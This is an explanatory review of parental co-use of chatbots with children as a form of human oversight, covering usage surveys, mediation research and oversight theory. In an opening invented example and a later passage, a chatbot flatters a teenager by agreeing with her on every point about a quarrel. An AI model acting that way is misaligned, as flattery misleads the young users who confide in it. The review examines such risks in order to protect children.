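# Parental co-use as a form of human oversight for children's AI use

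## What is parental co-use, and in what sense is it oversight?

Parental co-use means that a parent and child use the same medium together. Researchers first studied it with television, where they call it co-viewing, and later with video games, the internet and phones. With artificial intelligence, it usually means sharing a general-purpose chatbot such as ChatGPT or Gemini. Co-use is one form of parental mediation, the research term for anything parents do to manage, share or interpret their children's use of media.

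In an invented example of co-use, a 13-year-old is preparing a class talk on whether schools should ban phones. She asks a chatbot for evidence and gets a confident paragraph that cites a study. Her father, sitting next to her, asks who the students in the study were. They look it up and find that the study was done on university students, and she rewrites the paragraph. Later she tells the chatbot about a quarrel with a friend, and it agrees with her on every point. Her father asks what it would have told the friend if the friend had typed first.

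The father caught a misleading answer before it went into the talk, which is a domestic form of human oversight of AI. He also showed his daughter a question she can ask when he isn't there. Nobody seems to have directly measured whether sessions like this reduce harm to children from AI. The available evidence comes from decades of research on older media and the first small studies of families using chatbots.

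### How many children use chatbots, and for what

*Teens, Social Media and AI Chatbots 2025* (Faverio and Sidoti, 2025) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 1,458 American teenagers aged 13 to 17, conducted in September and October 2025. In the survey, 64% said they used chatbots, and about three in ten said they did so daily, including 16% who used them several times a day or almost constantly. Use was common even among those aged 13 and 14, at 57%, compared with 68% among those aged 15 to 17. ChatGPT was the most widely used, at 59%, followed by Gemini at 23% and Meta AI at 20%.

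*How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) reports that the same teenagers had most commonly used chatbots for searching for information (57%), schoolwork (54%) and fun or entertainment (47%). Fewer had used one for casual conversation (16%) or for emotional support or advice (12%). One in ten said they did all or most of their schoolwork with a chatbot's help. Parents know about only part of this, since 51% of them told Pew that their teenager used chatbots (McClain and colleagues, *What parents say about their teen's AI use*, 2026).

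British figures are newer and cover younger children. The communications regulator published *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* on 24 November 2026 (Ofcom, 2026). *When Children Turn to AI Chatbots for More Than Homework* (2026), by the online-safety education group Children of the Digital Age, reports that the survey reached 2,004 children aged 8 to 17 and their parents in August and September 2026, and that 81% of the children who go online had used a chatbot in the previous six months. Among these users, 53% had used chatbots for schoolwork or homework and 9% for company or someone to talk to. Telecompaper's *Young people leading use of AI chatbots in UK* adds that 35% of the child users do so daily and that the adult figure is 64%, but it gives the 81% for ages 11 to 17. If that range is right, the share among all 8- to 17-year-olds is presumably lower.

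According to the news site DIGIT's summary of an earlier Ofcom report, 56% of 8- to 17-year-olds said they used AI. This is not directly comparable with the later figure of 81%, which is for chatbots rather than "AI". Many children also did not seem to tell different AI tools apart, according to the earlier report.

Children's use of AI for companionship is harder to count than their use of it for homework. An AI companion is a conversational AI built or used for social, emotional or romantic conversation. Some products are mainly for this, such as Character.ai, where users chat with invented characters. In Faverio and Sidoti's survey, 9% of American teenagers used it, with 14% in households earning under $75,000 a year and 7% in those above. But children can also confide in ChatGPT, so counting users of companion apps misses much of this use. *Me Myself AI* (2025), by the British online-safety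 organisation Internet Matters, found that 23% of children who use chatbots had sought advice from them, and that 35% said it felt like talking to a friend, compared with 50% among vulnerable children. It also found that 12% of the child users talked to chatbots because they had nobody else to speak with, which is a problem for any safeguard that depends on having a parent close by.

### From television to chatbots

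The vocabulary of parental mediation comes from television research. In *Developing a scale to assess three styles of television mediation*, Valkenburg, Krcmar and colleagues (1999) interviewed random samples of Dutch parents by telephone, 123 in a pilot and 519 in the main study, about what they did about television. They then used principal components analysis, which groups questions that people tend to answer alike, and found three styles: restrictive mediation, instructive mediation (which most later authors call active mediation) and social co-viewing. Parents' worries about television's bad effects helped predict which style they used. *Measuring Mediation* (2019) calls the study a milestone and says that later research on screen viewing followed its three scales.

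Many later findings about "co-viewing" rest on these fifteen questions or similar ones. CCAM's *Television Mediation Scale*, a page from a Dutch research centre, reproduces them all, five for each style, with answers from "never" to "often". The active items cover how often the parent explains what something on television really means, or points out why some things that actors do are bad. The restrictive items cover viewing hours and forbidden programmes. The co-viewing items cover whether parent and child watch together because they both like a programme, or just for fun, and whether they laugh together at what they see. None of the five co-viewing items covers whether the parent says anything critical, so a father who laughs with his son at a violent comedy can score high on co-viewing.

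Researchers then applied the three types to internet use. *What Parents Can See* (2026), a study of how parents and teenagers discuss AI companions on Reddit, traces active mediation, restriction and co-use to Livingstone and Helsper (2008), a standard reference on parents and children's internet use. Parents also gained new strategies online. *Understanding Parents' Desires in Moderating Children's Interactions with GenAI Chatbots* (2026) separates rules about sites and time online from technical restriction, in which filters or parental controls enforce the limit automatically. It also describes "active safety mediation", which is talk about online dangers before or while the child is online. Checking up on a child's use became a separate strategy, called monitoring or supervision.

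Clark (2011) added a further strategy, participatory learning. In the older scheme, the parent acts on the child. *What Parents Can See* traces Clark's addition to work that took account of children's own agency and of the emotional labour in digital family life. Participatory learning suits chatbots because in many homes the child is the one who knows how a chatbot works.

Zhang, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Families' Use and Mediation of Generative AI*, applied the scheme to AI. They interviewed 12 American families in which a parent and a child shared a ChatGPT account, and the strategies they describe are instructive, restrictive, co-use and supervision. The literature is very young, but they cite two earlier studies that found parents using the first three, so *What Parents Can See* goes a little too far in calling their study the only application of mediation theory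 to generative AI in families.

### Two meanings of "co-use"

Authors disagree on whether co-use includes talking. *Features of digital media which influence social interactions between adults and children* (Mathers, Kolancali and colleagues, 2025) defines it as sharing the experience without active guidance or discussion. It calls the talk "active mediation" and groups the two under "joint media engagement". *Children's Privacy Reasoning About Deceptive Patterns in Mobile Apps* (2026) defines co-use more loosely, as parents using media with their children "without necessarily discussing it". Zhang and colleagues define it simply as parents and children using media together, and one of their opening scenes includes discussion, with a parent in a family debate proposing that ChatGPT settle the matter.

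This matters for reading the evidence because a study that finds no effect from co-use may have measured people sitting next to each other, while one that finds a benefit may have measured conversation. From here on, "co-use" means shared use with or without discussion, and the narrower practices have their own names. The examples in the table are illustrative.

| Term | What the parent does | Example with a chatbot |
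|---|---|---|
| Restrictive mediation | Sets rules or technical limits on time, content or access | Blocks companion apps; allows no chatbot after nine |
| Active mediation | Talks with the child about content or use, during or after it | Asks over dinner what the chatbot said about the history essay |
| Silent co-use | Uses the medium with the child but does not comment on the content | Sits beside the child and reads along |
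| Shared use with discussion | Combines co-use and active mediation | Questions an answer together with the child, as on the sofa |
| Supervision | Checks the child's use without taking part | Reads the chat history; receives an alert |

When people recommend co-use as a protection, they usually mean shared use with discussion, and that is the practice to assess. Families mix all of these practices, often in one evening.

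### When oversight works

"Human oversight" is a term from the regulation of AI in places like hospitals and hiring offices. The European Union's AI Act, for example, requires that people be able to oversee high-risk systems effectively. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, asked what "effectively" should mean. They take the main purpose of oversight to be the reduction of risk, and conclude that the person in charge needs four things:

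- **Causal power.** The person can change what the system does, or at least what comes of it.
- **Epistemic access.** The person knows enough about the situation to see the risk and to know which action would reduce it.
- **Self-control.** The person can decide on an action and carry it through, which rules out someone too tired or too bored to pay attention.
- **Fitting intentions.** The person actually wants to reduce the risk.

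All four conditions can be met to different degrees, and how much is enough depends on the setting. Sterz and colleagues were not writing about parents, so applying their conditions to a family extends their argument and is not a finding.

A parent cannot retrain a chatbot, but the definition does not require that. In one of Sterz and colleagues' examples, an AI tool recommends university applicants, and it may be enough that the overseer can disregard a recommendation and report the problem to the provider. A father using a chatbot with his daughter has about that much power. He can question an answer before she believes it, or close the laptop. A parent who reads the chat log two days later can still talk to the child or block the service, but it is too late to prevent any effect the conversation had. Sterz and colleagues state that a mere observer is not an effective overseer. By that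 standard, silent co-use is potential oversight, because the parent could step in but has not yet done so.

Co-use and supervision each have advantages for knowing what is going on. In a shared session the parent sees the exchange as it unfolds and the child's reaction, which no log records, but sees only that session. Supervision is broader, since it can in principle cover everything the child types. Alerts for worrying exchanges are a version of what Sterz and colleagues call preselection of outputs, which they expect to help an overseer.

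A parent who sees an answer may still be unable to judge it, for example because they don't know the chemistry involved. Parents may also be prone to automation bias, the habit of accepting a machine's output instead of checking it. This bias becomes more likely as a system becomes more reliable, because it is sensible to pay less attention to a system that is nearly always right. Better chatbots could therefore make their users, including parents, worse overseers. One remedy that Sterz and colleagues discuss is to let people make up their own minds before they see the machine's answer. At home, that would mean asking the child for a guess first. This takes little effort, but a technique proposed for professional decisions may not work the same way with a 13-year-old.

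A parent's self-control matters for oversight because the parent may be tired and short of time, for example at nine o'clock on a school night. Sterz and colleagues list both exhaustion and time pressure among the things that undermine oversight. Shared use needs attention throughout the session, while looking through a list of alerts takes a few minutes.

Most parents surely intend to keep their children from harm, but they want other things as well. Sterz and colleagues describe a manager who must prevent unfair hiring and also invite only the best candidates, two duties that conflict. A parent who wants the homework finished is in a similar position, because in co-use the parent is a user of the chatbot as well as its overseer. If the chatbot writes a paragraph good enough to hand in, the parent may be tempted to let it pass. A parent who only supervises has less of this conflict, or none.

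Co-use looks more marginal under a stricter definition of oversight. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines oversight as a deliberate activity that "does not arise incidentally", in which an organisation picks people for the role and trains them. No one selects or trains parents this way. The paper also distinguishes real-time oversight, in which a person corrects single outputs before they do harm, from systemic oversight, in which developers and others watch many cases and redesign the system. Co-use can only be real-time oversight, for one child at a time. If a chatbot flatters every teenager who tells it about a quarrel, a father who asks a good question can protect his own child without changing the replies other teenagers get.

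Gaube and colleagues also warn that badly designed oversight can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do it. This concern seems right for any company that points to parents as a safeguard but gives them no practical way to see their children's AI use or join in. The paper's test of effectiveness, whether oversight makes harm less likely or less severe, is also useful for families. By that test, co-use that families enjoy, or that makes parents feel in control, is effective only if it also reduces harm.

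### Teaching the child to judge alone

Co-use aims at more than workplace oversight does, because it is also meant to teach the person it protects. A senior radiologist who checks an AI's reading of a scan is protecting the patient, and isn't expected to teach the patient radiology. A parent who questions a chatbot's answer out loud hopes the child will learn to do the same when alone. *Children's Privacy Reasoning About Deceptive Patterns in Mobile Apps* gives this as the reason for studying mediation, since children increasingly encounter manipulative design with no parent around and have to rely on what they already understand.

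Mathers and colleagues report three ways such learning might happen, drawn from earlier research on young children learning words and stories from apps and e-books. The adult can direct the child's attention to what matters, support the child's thinking (for instance by giving practice in recalling information), and give social feedback that helps the child interpret the content. It is an extrapolation to assume that the same mechanisms would teach a teenager to distrust a fluent paragraph.

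Because of this double aim, the protection co-use can offer depends on two quantities, coverage and carry-over. Coverage is the share of a child's AI use during which a parent is taking part. Carry-over is the effect of the shared sessions on how the child later uses AI alone. If a parent joins one session in twenty, coverage is 5%, and even a perfect overseer can step in only during that 5%. Protection during the other 95% depends on carry-over or other safeguards. Supervision isn't limited to the sessions a parent joins, but a parent who silently reads logs doesn't teach the child how to weigh an answer.

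### Reading the numbers: r and g

Studies of parental mediation often report their results as a correlation, written r. It runs from -1 to 1 and measures how closely two things vary together, such as how much parents discuss media and how often their children run into trouble online. Squaring r gives the share of variation the two have in common. In this example, an r of -0.10 would mean that more discussion goes along with slightly less trouble, and that the two share 1% of their variation. A correlation does not show that one causes the other. Discussion may prevent trouble, or trouble may change how much families talk.

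Hedges' g is the difference between two groups' average scores, typically in an experiment. It is expressed in standard deviations (the usual measure of how widely scores spread), with a small correction for small samples. Mathers and colleagues pooled 15 experiments on whether the design of apps and e-books changes how adults and young children interact while using them, and got a g of 0.56. If scores follow a bell curve, the average pair with the special design did better than about 71% of the pairs without it.

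## What do experiments show when an adult watches or talks with a child?

In these experiments, researchers decide which adults talk and which keep quiet. If one group of children then does better, the adults' behaviour is a more likely cause than some difference between talkative and quiet families, which surveys cannot fully rule out. None of the experiments used a chatbot. Most measured what small children learned from videos, while a smaller and older set measured aggression after violent television, which is closer to the question of harm.

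### How much an adult adds to learning

The broadest summary of the learning experiments is a meta-analysis by Taylor, Sala and colleagues (2024), *Does adult-child co-use during digital media use improve children's learning*. It pooled 100 effect sizes from 17 studies published between 1977 and 2022, many of which measured several outcomes. The combined effect was a g of 0.252 in favour of the children who had an adult with them. Excluding five extreme results lowers the estimate to 0.198 (95% confidence interval 0.059 to 0.337), which is the headline figure. The reported sample of 1,288 children counts one group of 83 twice, because two of the papers reported on the same children.

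An effect of 0.198 is small. If scores follow a bell curve, the average child with an adult scored higher than about 58% of the comparison children, compared with 50% if there were no effect. The true effect may be smaller still, since studies with positive results are more likely to be published. Two methods of correcting for this gave 0.170 and 0.143, and Taylor and colleagues settle on about 0.15. Results also vary between studies. They estimate that the true effect in a new study of the same kind could plausibly be anywhere from -0.177 to 0.573, so some ways of joining in may have no effect or even lower children's scores.

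This average mixes the benefit of company with the benefit of talk, because the comparison groups differed. Some comparison children watched or played alone, or while the adult in the room was busy with something else. Others had an adult beside them who watched in silence, and in some studies the video included questions for the children while the adult said nothing. The adults in the co-use groups varied too. In eight studies, a researcher sat with the child and followed a script. Parents took part in the other nine, and in four of these the researchers asked them to watch or play with the child but didn't tell them how. Taylor and colleagues call all of this "co-use", but much of it is shared use with discussion.

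Taylor and colleagues also tested whether an adult helps more under some conditions than others. They found no significant difference by the child's age, the medium, the type of co-use or the kind of comparison group, but they warn that they may have missed real differences. Fifteen of the 17 studies used video or television, one used an app and one used video chat, which leaves very little to compare. These results therefore don't show that talking with a child is no better than just sitting there.

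One moderator, the type of test, looked important at first. The effect was 0.347 on tests that the researchers had devised themselves and -0.088, close to zero, on standardised tests. The difference was not significant without the outliers (p = 0.085), but it makes sense, because a mother who talks her son through a story about a duck will probably teach him more about the duck than about words in general.

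The meta-analysis left out e-books because they lend themselves to sharing, much as paper books do. Mathers and colleagues describe an experiment by Korat and Shneor (2019) that compared the effects of a mother's help and a design feature, a built-in dictionary. Preschoolers read an e-book with or without the dictionary, either alone or with their mother. Vocabulary grew most among children who had both their mother and the dictionary, followed by those with only the dictionary, those with only their mother, and those with neither.

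### A trial of questions against comments

A trial in the Taylor pool tested more closely what the adult should do. Strouse, O'Doherty and Troseth (2013), in *Effective co-viewing*, gave DVDs of children's stories to 81 parents of three-year-olds for viewing at home over four weeks. They trained one group of parents in dialogic questioning, a technique for reading picture books aloud in which the child gradually takes over telling the story.

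*The Effects of an Enhanced eBook on Parent Dialogic Reading Behaviors* lists the technique's steps for books in order: prompt, evaluate, expand and recall. Suppose a father pauses a video and asks his daughter what the duck is doing. She says "swim". He tells her she is right, adds that the duck is swimming across the pond to find its mother, and asks her to say it back to him. A parent can also prompt the child to finish a sentence, remember what happened earlier, or connect the story to her own life ("When did you last see a duck?").

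The other three groups let the researchers separate questions from comments, and a parent's questions from questions in general:

| Group | What happened during the video | Story vocabulary and comprehension after four weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogic questioning | The parent paused, asked questions and encouraged the child to tell parts of the story | Highest |
| On-screen questioner | An actress in the video asked questions of the same kind | In between |
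| Directed attention | The parent paused and commented but asked no questions | Among the two lowest |
| Usual viewing | The parent showed the video as the family normally would | Among the two lowest |

Children in the questioning group scored significantly higher than those in the directed-attention and usual-viewing groups. The directed-attention group ranked in the bottom half, which is surprising because those parents also sat with their children, stopped the video and commented on it, as most people would expect in good co-viewing. The questions seem to have helped because the child had to produce an answer.

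The trial is less clear about plain co-viewing. According to Vanderbilt University's *Parent-led discussion enhances children’s learning from television* (2011), usual viewing "often meant little or no interaction", so some of these parents presumably talked, some watched in silence and some left the room. The comparison therefore shows what training adds to ordinary family habits, but doesn't isolate the effect of a parent watching silently.

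The researchers also gave the children a standardised vocabulary test before and after, which could show whether they had become better at learning or had only learned these stories. Children in both groups with an interacting parent improved on their earlier scores, but Strouse's dissertation on the trial, *Dialogic video*, reports no difference between the groups on this test. The improvement could therefore have come from three-year-olds being a month older and taking the same kind of test again. The trial found a clear benefit for the material that parent and child had gone through together, but little sign that it carried over beyond that.

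The need for a live questioner may fade quickly with age. *Preschoolers Benefit Equally From Video Chat, Pseudo-Contingent Video, and Live Book Reading* compared preschoolers who heard a story from a reader in the room, from one on a video call or from a recording made to seem responsive. The three groups did about equally well on vocabulary and comprehension. With fewer than 60 children in all, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference, so "equally" is a bit strong. The technique may also work best with younger children. *Interactive Elaborative Storytelling* cites a meta-analysis of dialogic reading with books that found moderate to large gains in vocabulary (0.42 overall and 0.59 for words children could use themselves), but smaller gains in kindergarten than in preschool. These results don't establish that the technique would help a 13-year-old using a chatbot as much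 as it helps a three-year-old.

### Comments on violent television

The closest experiments on whether co-viewing protects children, rather than helps them learn, are about television violence, and several are more than forty years old. *Influence of Media Violence on Youth* (Anderson et al., 2003) describes three in which children watched a violent programme and some of them heard another person criticise the violence. Hicks (1968) found that children whose companion had criticised it were less likely to behave aggressively straight afterwards than children whose companion had stayed silent. Corder-Bolz (1980) found the same for aggressive attitudes. Horton and Santogrossi (1978) found that children who had heard the criticism were quicker to tell an adult that other children were fighting.

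Nathanson and Cantor (2000), in *Reducing the aggression-promoting effect of violent cartoons by increasing children's fictional involvement*, tested a subtler approach than criticism. Their 351 participants were in second to sixth grade (roughly ages 7 to 12). Some were encouraged to think about how the victim felt, either before or while watching a violent cartoon. Boys who watched without this encouragement were more prone to aggression afterward than boys in a control group, but boys who received it showed no such increase. Neither the cartoon nor the encouragement had any effect on girls.

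The result for girls illustrates that a safeguard can only show a benefit where there is some harm to prevent. If a given kind of chatbot use does a child no harm, a parent's questions about it can't reduce harm. The result for boys is encouraging, but the researchers measured only a tendency after a single cartoon, and did not track whether the boys fought less in the following weeks.

*Media and Violence* (2003), a review of this literature, concludes that adults' comments before or during a programme can reduce its effect on children's aggressiveness "under some circumstances", which seems about right. The evidence on advertising is weaker because the comparable finding comes from a survey. *Mapping Parental Mediation and Making Connections with Media Literacy* (Mendoza, 2007) describes this survey, by Buijzen and Valkenburg (2005), of children aged 8 to 12 and their parents. Advertising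 seemed to affect children less in families that discussed it openly than in families that relied on rules and obedience.

### Why talking might help

Mathers and colleagues list three mechanisms for learning: directing attention, supporting the child's thinking and giving social feedback. The evidence for some is stronger than for others. Attention is the easiest to observe. Taylor and colleagues cite an experiment in which three- and four-year-olds looked at a video for longer when an adult watched with them than when they watched a different video alone. But attention can't be the whole explanation, because the commenting parents in the 2013 trial directed attention throughout, as their group's name implies, with little benefit.

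Scaffolding, the psychologists' term for supporting a child's thinking, means giving her just enough help to do what she can't yet do alone. In a study by Clarke-Stewart and Beck (1999), five-year-olds whose mothers watched a film with them and used scaffolding strategies afterwards could retell it better than those whose mothers did not use the strategies or who had watched alone. In Roseberry and colleagues' experiment (2009), children under three learned a new verb from a video only if a live adult then acted it out and named it for them. Because the adults in both studies helped after the viewing, busy parents might be able to provide some of the benefit of talking during a video by talking about it later, at least if the child still remembers what was on the screen.

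Children also learn from a parent's reactions whether to take what is on the screen seriously. In *Coviewing supports word learning*, Strouse, Troseth and colleagues (2018) had toddlers of about two and a half watch an actress on video teach a word. Some saw an actress who responded to them, and some had a parent who modelled how to respond to her. Both increased the children's engagement, but only the parent's modelling helped them learn more words. Strouse and colleagues suggest that the parent may have shown the child what the video was meant to represent, so that the child could treat it as a source of information about the real world.

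This mechanism could work against safety. Children benefit from learning that an educational video is worth listening to, but a parent who nods along and copies down a chatbot's answer may teach them the same thing about a source that is sometimes wrong. This is an extrapolation from studies of toddlers, and no experiment with teenagers seems to have tested it.

When content is harmful, the adult can argue against it. According to Anderson and colleagues, an intervention to reduce the effect of violent media must either cut exposure or make the child less likely to identify with the aggressor, to see the violence as realistic and justified, or to find it acceptable. Wilson (2008) also lists perceived realism and identification with characters among the factors that affect children's susceptibility to media. Nathanson and Cantor's encouragement to think about the victim fits this well, because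 a boy who is doing so is not imagining himself as the aggressor.

Anderson and colleagues concluded from the same argument in 2003 that there was little reason to expect general media literacy, the ability to analyse and evaluate media messages, to protect children from violent content. They knew of no valid research showing that it did. If something similar holds for AI, telling a child to "think critically about chatbots" may achieve little, while asking who took part in the study the chatbot has just cited may achieve more. This is a guess by analogy, and general scepticism may well work better against misinformation than against aggression.

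### Silence and lectures

Parents who watch with a child can go wrong by saying nothing. Mendoza quotes Nathanson's explanation that children may take a parent's silent presence as a sign of approval. This is plausible, because a boy whose mother watches a whole fight scene without a word has no sign that she objects to it.

The evidence for silent endorsement is weaker than the idea's popularity suggests. In a survey by Nathanson (1999), children whose parents watched violent television with them and said nothing about the violence had more aggressive attitudes than normal. But Mendoza also reports that parents who like violent television are more likely to watch it with their children, so the children's attitudes may have come from their parents' tastes rather than the silence. The experiments by Hicks and Corder-Bolz don't settle the matter either. They compared a critical companion with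 a silent one, so they can't show whether criticism helps or silence harms. A direct test would have to compare children who watch with a silent parent to children who watch alone.

On a cautious reading, a parent who silently co-uses a chatbot with a child probably provides little protection and might do some harm. The parent can avoid that risk by talking during the session.

An adult's comments can also do harm, particularly with older children. Nathanson and Botta (2003) surveyed students and their parents about how they had talked about television and about the students' body image. Students whose parents had discussed a programme's plot and characters tended to have a better body image, while those whose parents had discussed incidental details, such as how thin the actors were, tended to have a worse one. A father who tells his daughter that the actresses are unrealistically thin means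 well, but he also draws her attention to their thinness. However, parents may have raised the subject because their children were already unhappy with their bodies, and the students were recalling conversations from years earlier.

Rules seem to provoke a similar reaction. In another of Nathanson's surveys (2002), adolescents whose parents restricted their viewing thought less of their parents, liked the forbidden content more and were keener to watch it with friends. Lectures are different from rules, but adolescents may not see much difference between them.

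In the best experimental evidence on lecturing that Anderson and colleagues describe, lecturing failed but did not backfire. Huesmann and colleagues (1983) gave children aged 7 and 8 training sessions on how television differs from real life. The sessions changed neither their attitudes nor their aggressive behaviour. The next year, the researchers asked the same children to help make a video for other children whom television had "fooled" or harmed. Each child wrote and presented an essay on why it is bad to imitate television violence. Four months later, according to their classmates, their aggression had risen significantly less than that of a randomly assigned comparison group.

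Linz, Fuson and Donnerstein (1990) used much the same method with college men, who wrote essays criticizing either television or myths about sexual violence, read them on camera and watched the recordings. They were then less likely than men in control groups to blame the victim in a mock rape trial. In both experiments, people seem to have persuaded themselves by making the case to someone else. This agrees with the 2013 trial, in which children learned more when they had to answer than when they only listened. A parent could easily apply this to a chatbot by asking the child to explain to a younger brother why the chatbot's answer might be wrong, though no one seems to have tested this in an experiment.

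### Small samples, short sessions and trained adults

Most of the learning experiments were too small to reliably detect the effect they tested for. A comparison of two groups needs about 700 children in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect size of 0.15. The studies in the Taylor pool ranged from 23 to 128 children in total. Pooling small studies can give a fair estimate only if the studies are sound, and 16 of the 17 had a high risk of bias in at least one respect. Twelve did not use standardised measures, and 11 did not report how many families had dropped out.

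Most of the experiments also measured outcomes immediately. Those on critical comments tested children right after the programme, and Taylor and colleagues say that their meta-analysis can't show how long the learning lasts. Rare exceptions are Huesmann's four-month results and a school programme by Robinson and colleagues (2001), both described by Anderson and colleagues. The school programme combined 18 lessons over six months with ten days without television or video games, a budget of seven hours a week after that, and newsletters to parents. By the end of the school year, classmates rated the children as less aggressive than those at a comparison school, and observers recorded less verbal aggression. Physical aggression and parents' reports did not differ significantly. Because the programme also cut viewing and the study compared only two schools, it provides little evidence about the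 effect of discussion alone.

The adults in these experiments were often better prepared than a parent at home. Many were researchers following a script or parents told what to discuss. Without such instructions, parents ask fewer questions and use fewer new words when they share digital media than when they share books or toys, according to research that Mathers and colleagues cite. The average family will probably benefit less than families in trials that trained the parents.

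It is also easier for an adult to comment on a television show than on a chatbot's answers. The researchers had already seen the cartoon, so they could prepare the right comment, and every child in the group saw the same punches. A chatbot writes a new answer each time, so the parent reads it at the same moment as the child and has a few seconds to notice what is wrong and think of a good question.

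## Do children whose parents share and discuss media come to less harm?

Experiments can show how an adult's comments affect a child over the next half hour or, rarely, the next few months. To find out whether discussing media protects children in everyday life, researchers have mostly used surveys about how parents deal with media and what has happened to their children. On average, children whose parents discuss media with them come to slightly less harm of several kinds, but the results for co-use contradict each other. Surveys also leave it unclear whether the parents' behaviour reduces harm or is only correlated with something else that does. None of these studies is about chatbots.

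### What the meta-analyses found

*Does Parental Mediation of Media Influence Child Outcomes?* (Collier, Coyne and colleagues, 2016) pooled 57 studies in three meta-analyses, one each for active mediation (parents talking with children about media), restrictive mediation and co-viewing. The outcomes were media use, aggression, substance use and sexual behaviour. Active mediation had no significant correlation with the four outcomes combined, but when they were analysed separately it was associated with slightly less aggression (r = -0.08), sexual behaviour (-0.06) and substance use (-0.11). The largest of these correlations, for substance use, amounts to about 1% of shared variation.

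More restriction was also associated with slightly better outcomes overall (-0.06). But at face value, children did slightly worse the more their parents watched with them (co-viewing, +0.09).

The most likely explanation is that media use was one of the four outcomes. Watching television with a parent is itself media use, so co-viewing would go along with more media use even if it did no harm. The results for active mediation (talking with children about media) fit this explanation. It had a negative correlation with each of the other three outcomes but no significant correlation overall, presumably because media use pulled the average towards zero. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *How parental mediation relates to digital device use*, surveyed 1,235 Chinese schoolchildren and their parents and found a similar pattern. Co-use went along with better interaction between parent and child,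 but also with slightly more device use once they took that interaction into account.

Media use may not account for all of the +0.09. Parents' taste for violent television may explain the result of Nathanson's 1999 survey, and it could also produce a correlation between co-viewing and aggression. In any case, an average over such different outcomes is not evidence that co-viewing makes children aggressive.

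These overall averages are also fragile. In an earlier master's thesis with the same title, Collier (2015) pooled 69 studies and five outcomes. The average for co-viewing was again +0.09, but the average for restriction was +0.07, compared with -0.06 in the published article. Whatever the reason, the restriction average changed sign between two versions of one project, so it is too small to guide a parent.

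Chen and Shi (2019), in *Reducing Harm From Media*, got a clearer answer by analysing screen time and risk separately. They pooled 122 correlations from 52 studies with 74,159 participants. Restriction was more strongly linked than active mediation to spending less time on media. But active mediation and co-use were both more strongly linked than restriction to lower media-related risks, such as cyberbullying and exposure to sexual content.

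Co-use therefore looks slightly harmful in one meta-analysis and protective in the other. Much of the difference probably comes from how they treated time spent on media, which Chen and Shi did not average with the harms. The two also measured different harms. Aggression and substance use have many causes unrelated to screens, while cyberbullying happens through the medium that parent and child are discussing. "Co-use" may also have meant something different in newer studies. A parent and child can watch television together without talking, but at a shared computer they have to decide together what to click on, so they are more likely to talk.

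The result on time also deserves some weight, because a child who spends half as long on a risky site has less opportunity to run into trouble there, even if nobody discusses it. But restriction also takes away some of the medium's benefits, and it does nothing to make the remaining hours safer.

The largest and most recent of these meta-analyses, by Tan, Xu, Liang and Li (2025), covers 88 studies from 2008 to 2024. Its three-level design allows for the many correlations that one study often reports from the same children. According to Wang's *Parental mediation profiles across six European countries* (2026), Tan and colleagues found that "positive mediation" had the strongest link with positive digital wellbeing, while co-use was the most protective against negative digital wellbeing. They concluded that no single approach suits every purpose.

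This is the most favourable pooled result for co-use, but it is only a ranking, and co-use may rank first while still giving weak protection. *Meta-Analysis of the Associations between Digital Parenting and Children’s Positive Digital Well-being*, a conference paper that appears to come from the same project, reports 639 effect sizes and finds that co-use had a weaker link with positive outcomes than positive mediation did. Co-use may therefore do more to prevent harm than to help children thrive online.

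| Meta-analysis | Studies | Talk about media | Co-use | Restriction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collier and colleagues | 57 | No significant link overall, but slightly less aggression, sexual behaviour and substance use | Slightly worse outcomes overall, with media use counted among them | Slightly better outcomes overall |
| Chen and Shi | 52 | Stronger link with lower risk than restriction has | Stronger link with lower risk than restriction has | Stronger link with less screen time than active mediation has |
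| Tan and colleagues | 88 | Strongest link with positive wellbeing | Most protective against negative wellbeing | Strongest for neither |

An average over so many studies can't show what to expect for a particular child and medium. Chen and Shi found that the child's age, the type of risk, the medium and the culture all affected the results. According to Wang, the strategies became less effective as children entered adolescence, which is also when many start to use chatbots for more than homework. However, the conference paper found no significant difference by age for positive outcomes, a result described in its abstract as surprising.

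Even within social media, the results vary with the type of risk. *Parental mediation and the use of social networks* (2025), a systematic review, includes two studies in which adolescents whose parents used more active mediation were less likely to bully others online. Its results for restriction are more mixed. In some studies, children with more rules were less likely to be bullies, but another study found no relationship, and in one other, children with more rules had more contact with strangers.

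Parents may do better to combine strategies than to choose one. *Empowering Parents to Protect Children Against Online Risks Through Digital Parenting*, an umbrella review of 33 earlier reviews, concludes that combinations work best when parents adapt them to the child's stage of development and the family's circumstances. This seems sensible, but it makes the effect of co-use harder to isolate. If the families who do best combine discussion, rules and shared screen use, it is hard to tell from a survey which of the three helped.

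### A survey in which co-use did not reduce risk

*Parental Mediation of Children's Internet Use* (Livingstone and Helsper, 2008) reports the best-known result against co-use. In early 2004, interviewers questioned young people in homes across the United Kingdom about their internet use, while a parent filled in a separate questionnaire. The analysis covers those aged 12 to 17 and counts how many of 15 risks each teenager had encountered, including pornographic pop-ups (44%), nasty or hurtful comments (33%) and meeting in person someone they first met online (9%).

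Livingstone and Helsper then tested whether parents' practices helped predict the number of risks, after allowing for the child's age, sex and online skills and several of the parent's characteristics. "Active co-use" did not help predict it, with a coefficient of 0.05 (p = 0.27) on a scale similar to that of r, where negative numbers mean fewer risks. The p-value implies that the data are compatible with coefficients from about -0.04 to +0.14, which includes a very small benefit but hardly one of -0.08. The teenagers' own characteristics explained 28% of the variation in risk, and the parents' practices explained at most another 1%.

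Teenagers whose parents banned things like email, chat rooms, instant messaging and downloading did encounter slightly fewer risks (-0.12). Livingstone and Helsper point out that such bans also remove much of the internet's value for teenagers.

It is less clear how much the result counts against shared use with discussion, because the active co-use scale combined several practices, some much more common than others. While 64% of parents talked to their child about the internet and 46% watched the screen, only 18% sat with the child and went online together. The scale also included bans on giving out personal information or buying things. The question about sitting together was more closely associated with the bans on chat and email than with the other co-use questions. A mother who talked about the internet at dinner and glanced at the screen could therefore score fairly high without ever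 going online with her child.

The survey also measured risks rather than harm. A girl who closes a pornographic pop-up and forgets it has met the same risk as one who lies awake over it. A girl's conversation with her father might greatly change what happens after she sees the pop-up, even if it doesn't make her less likely to see it.

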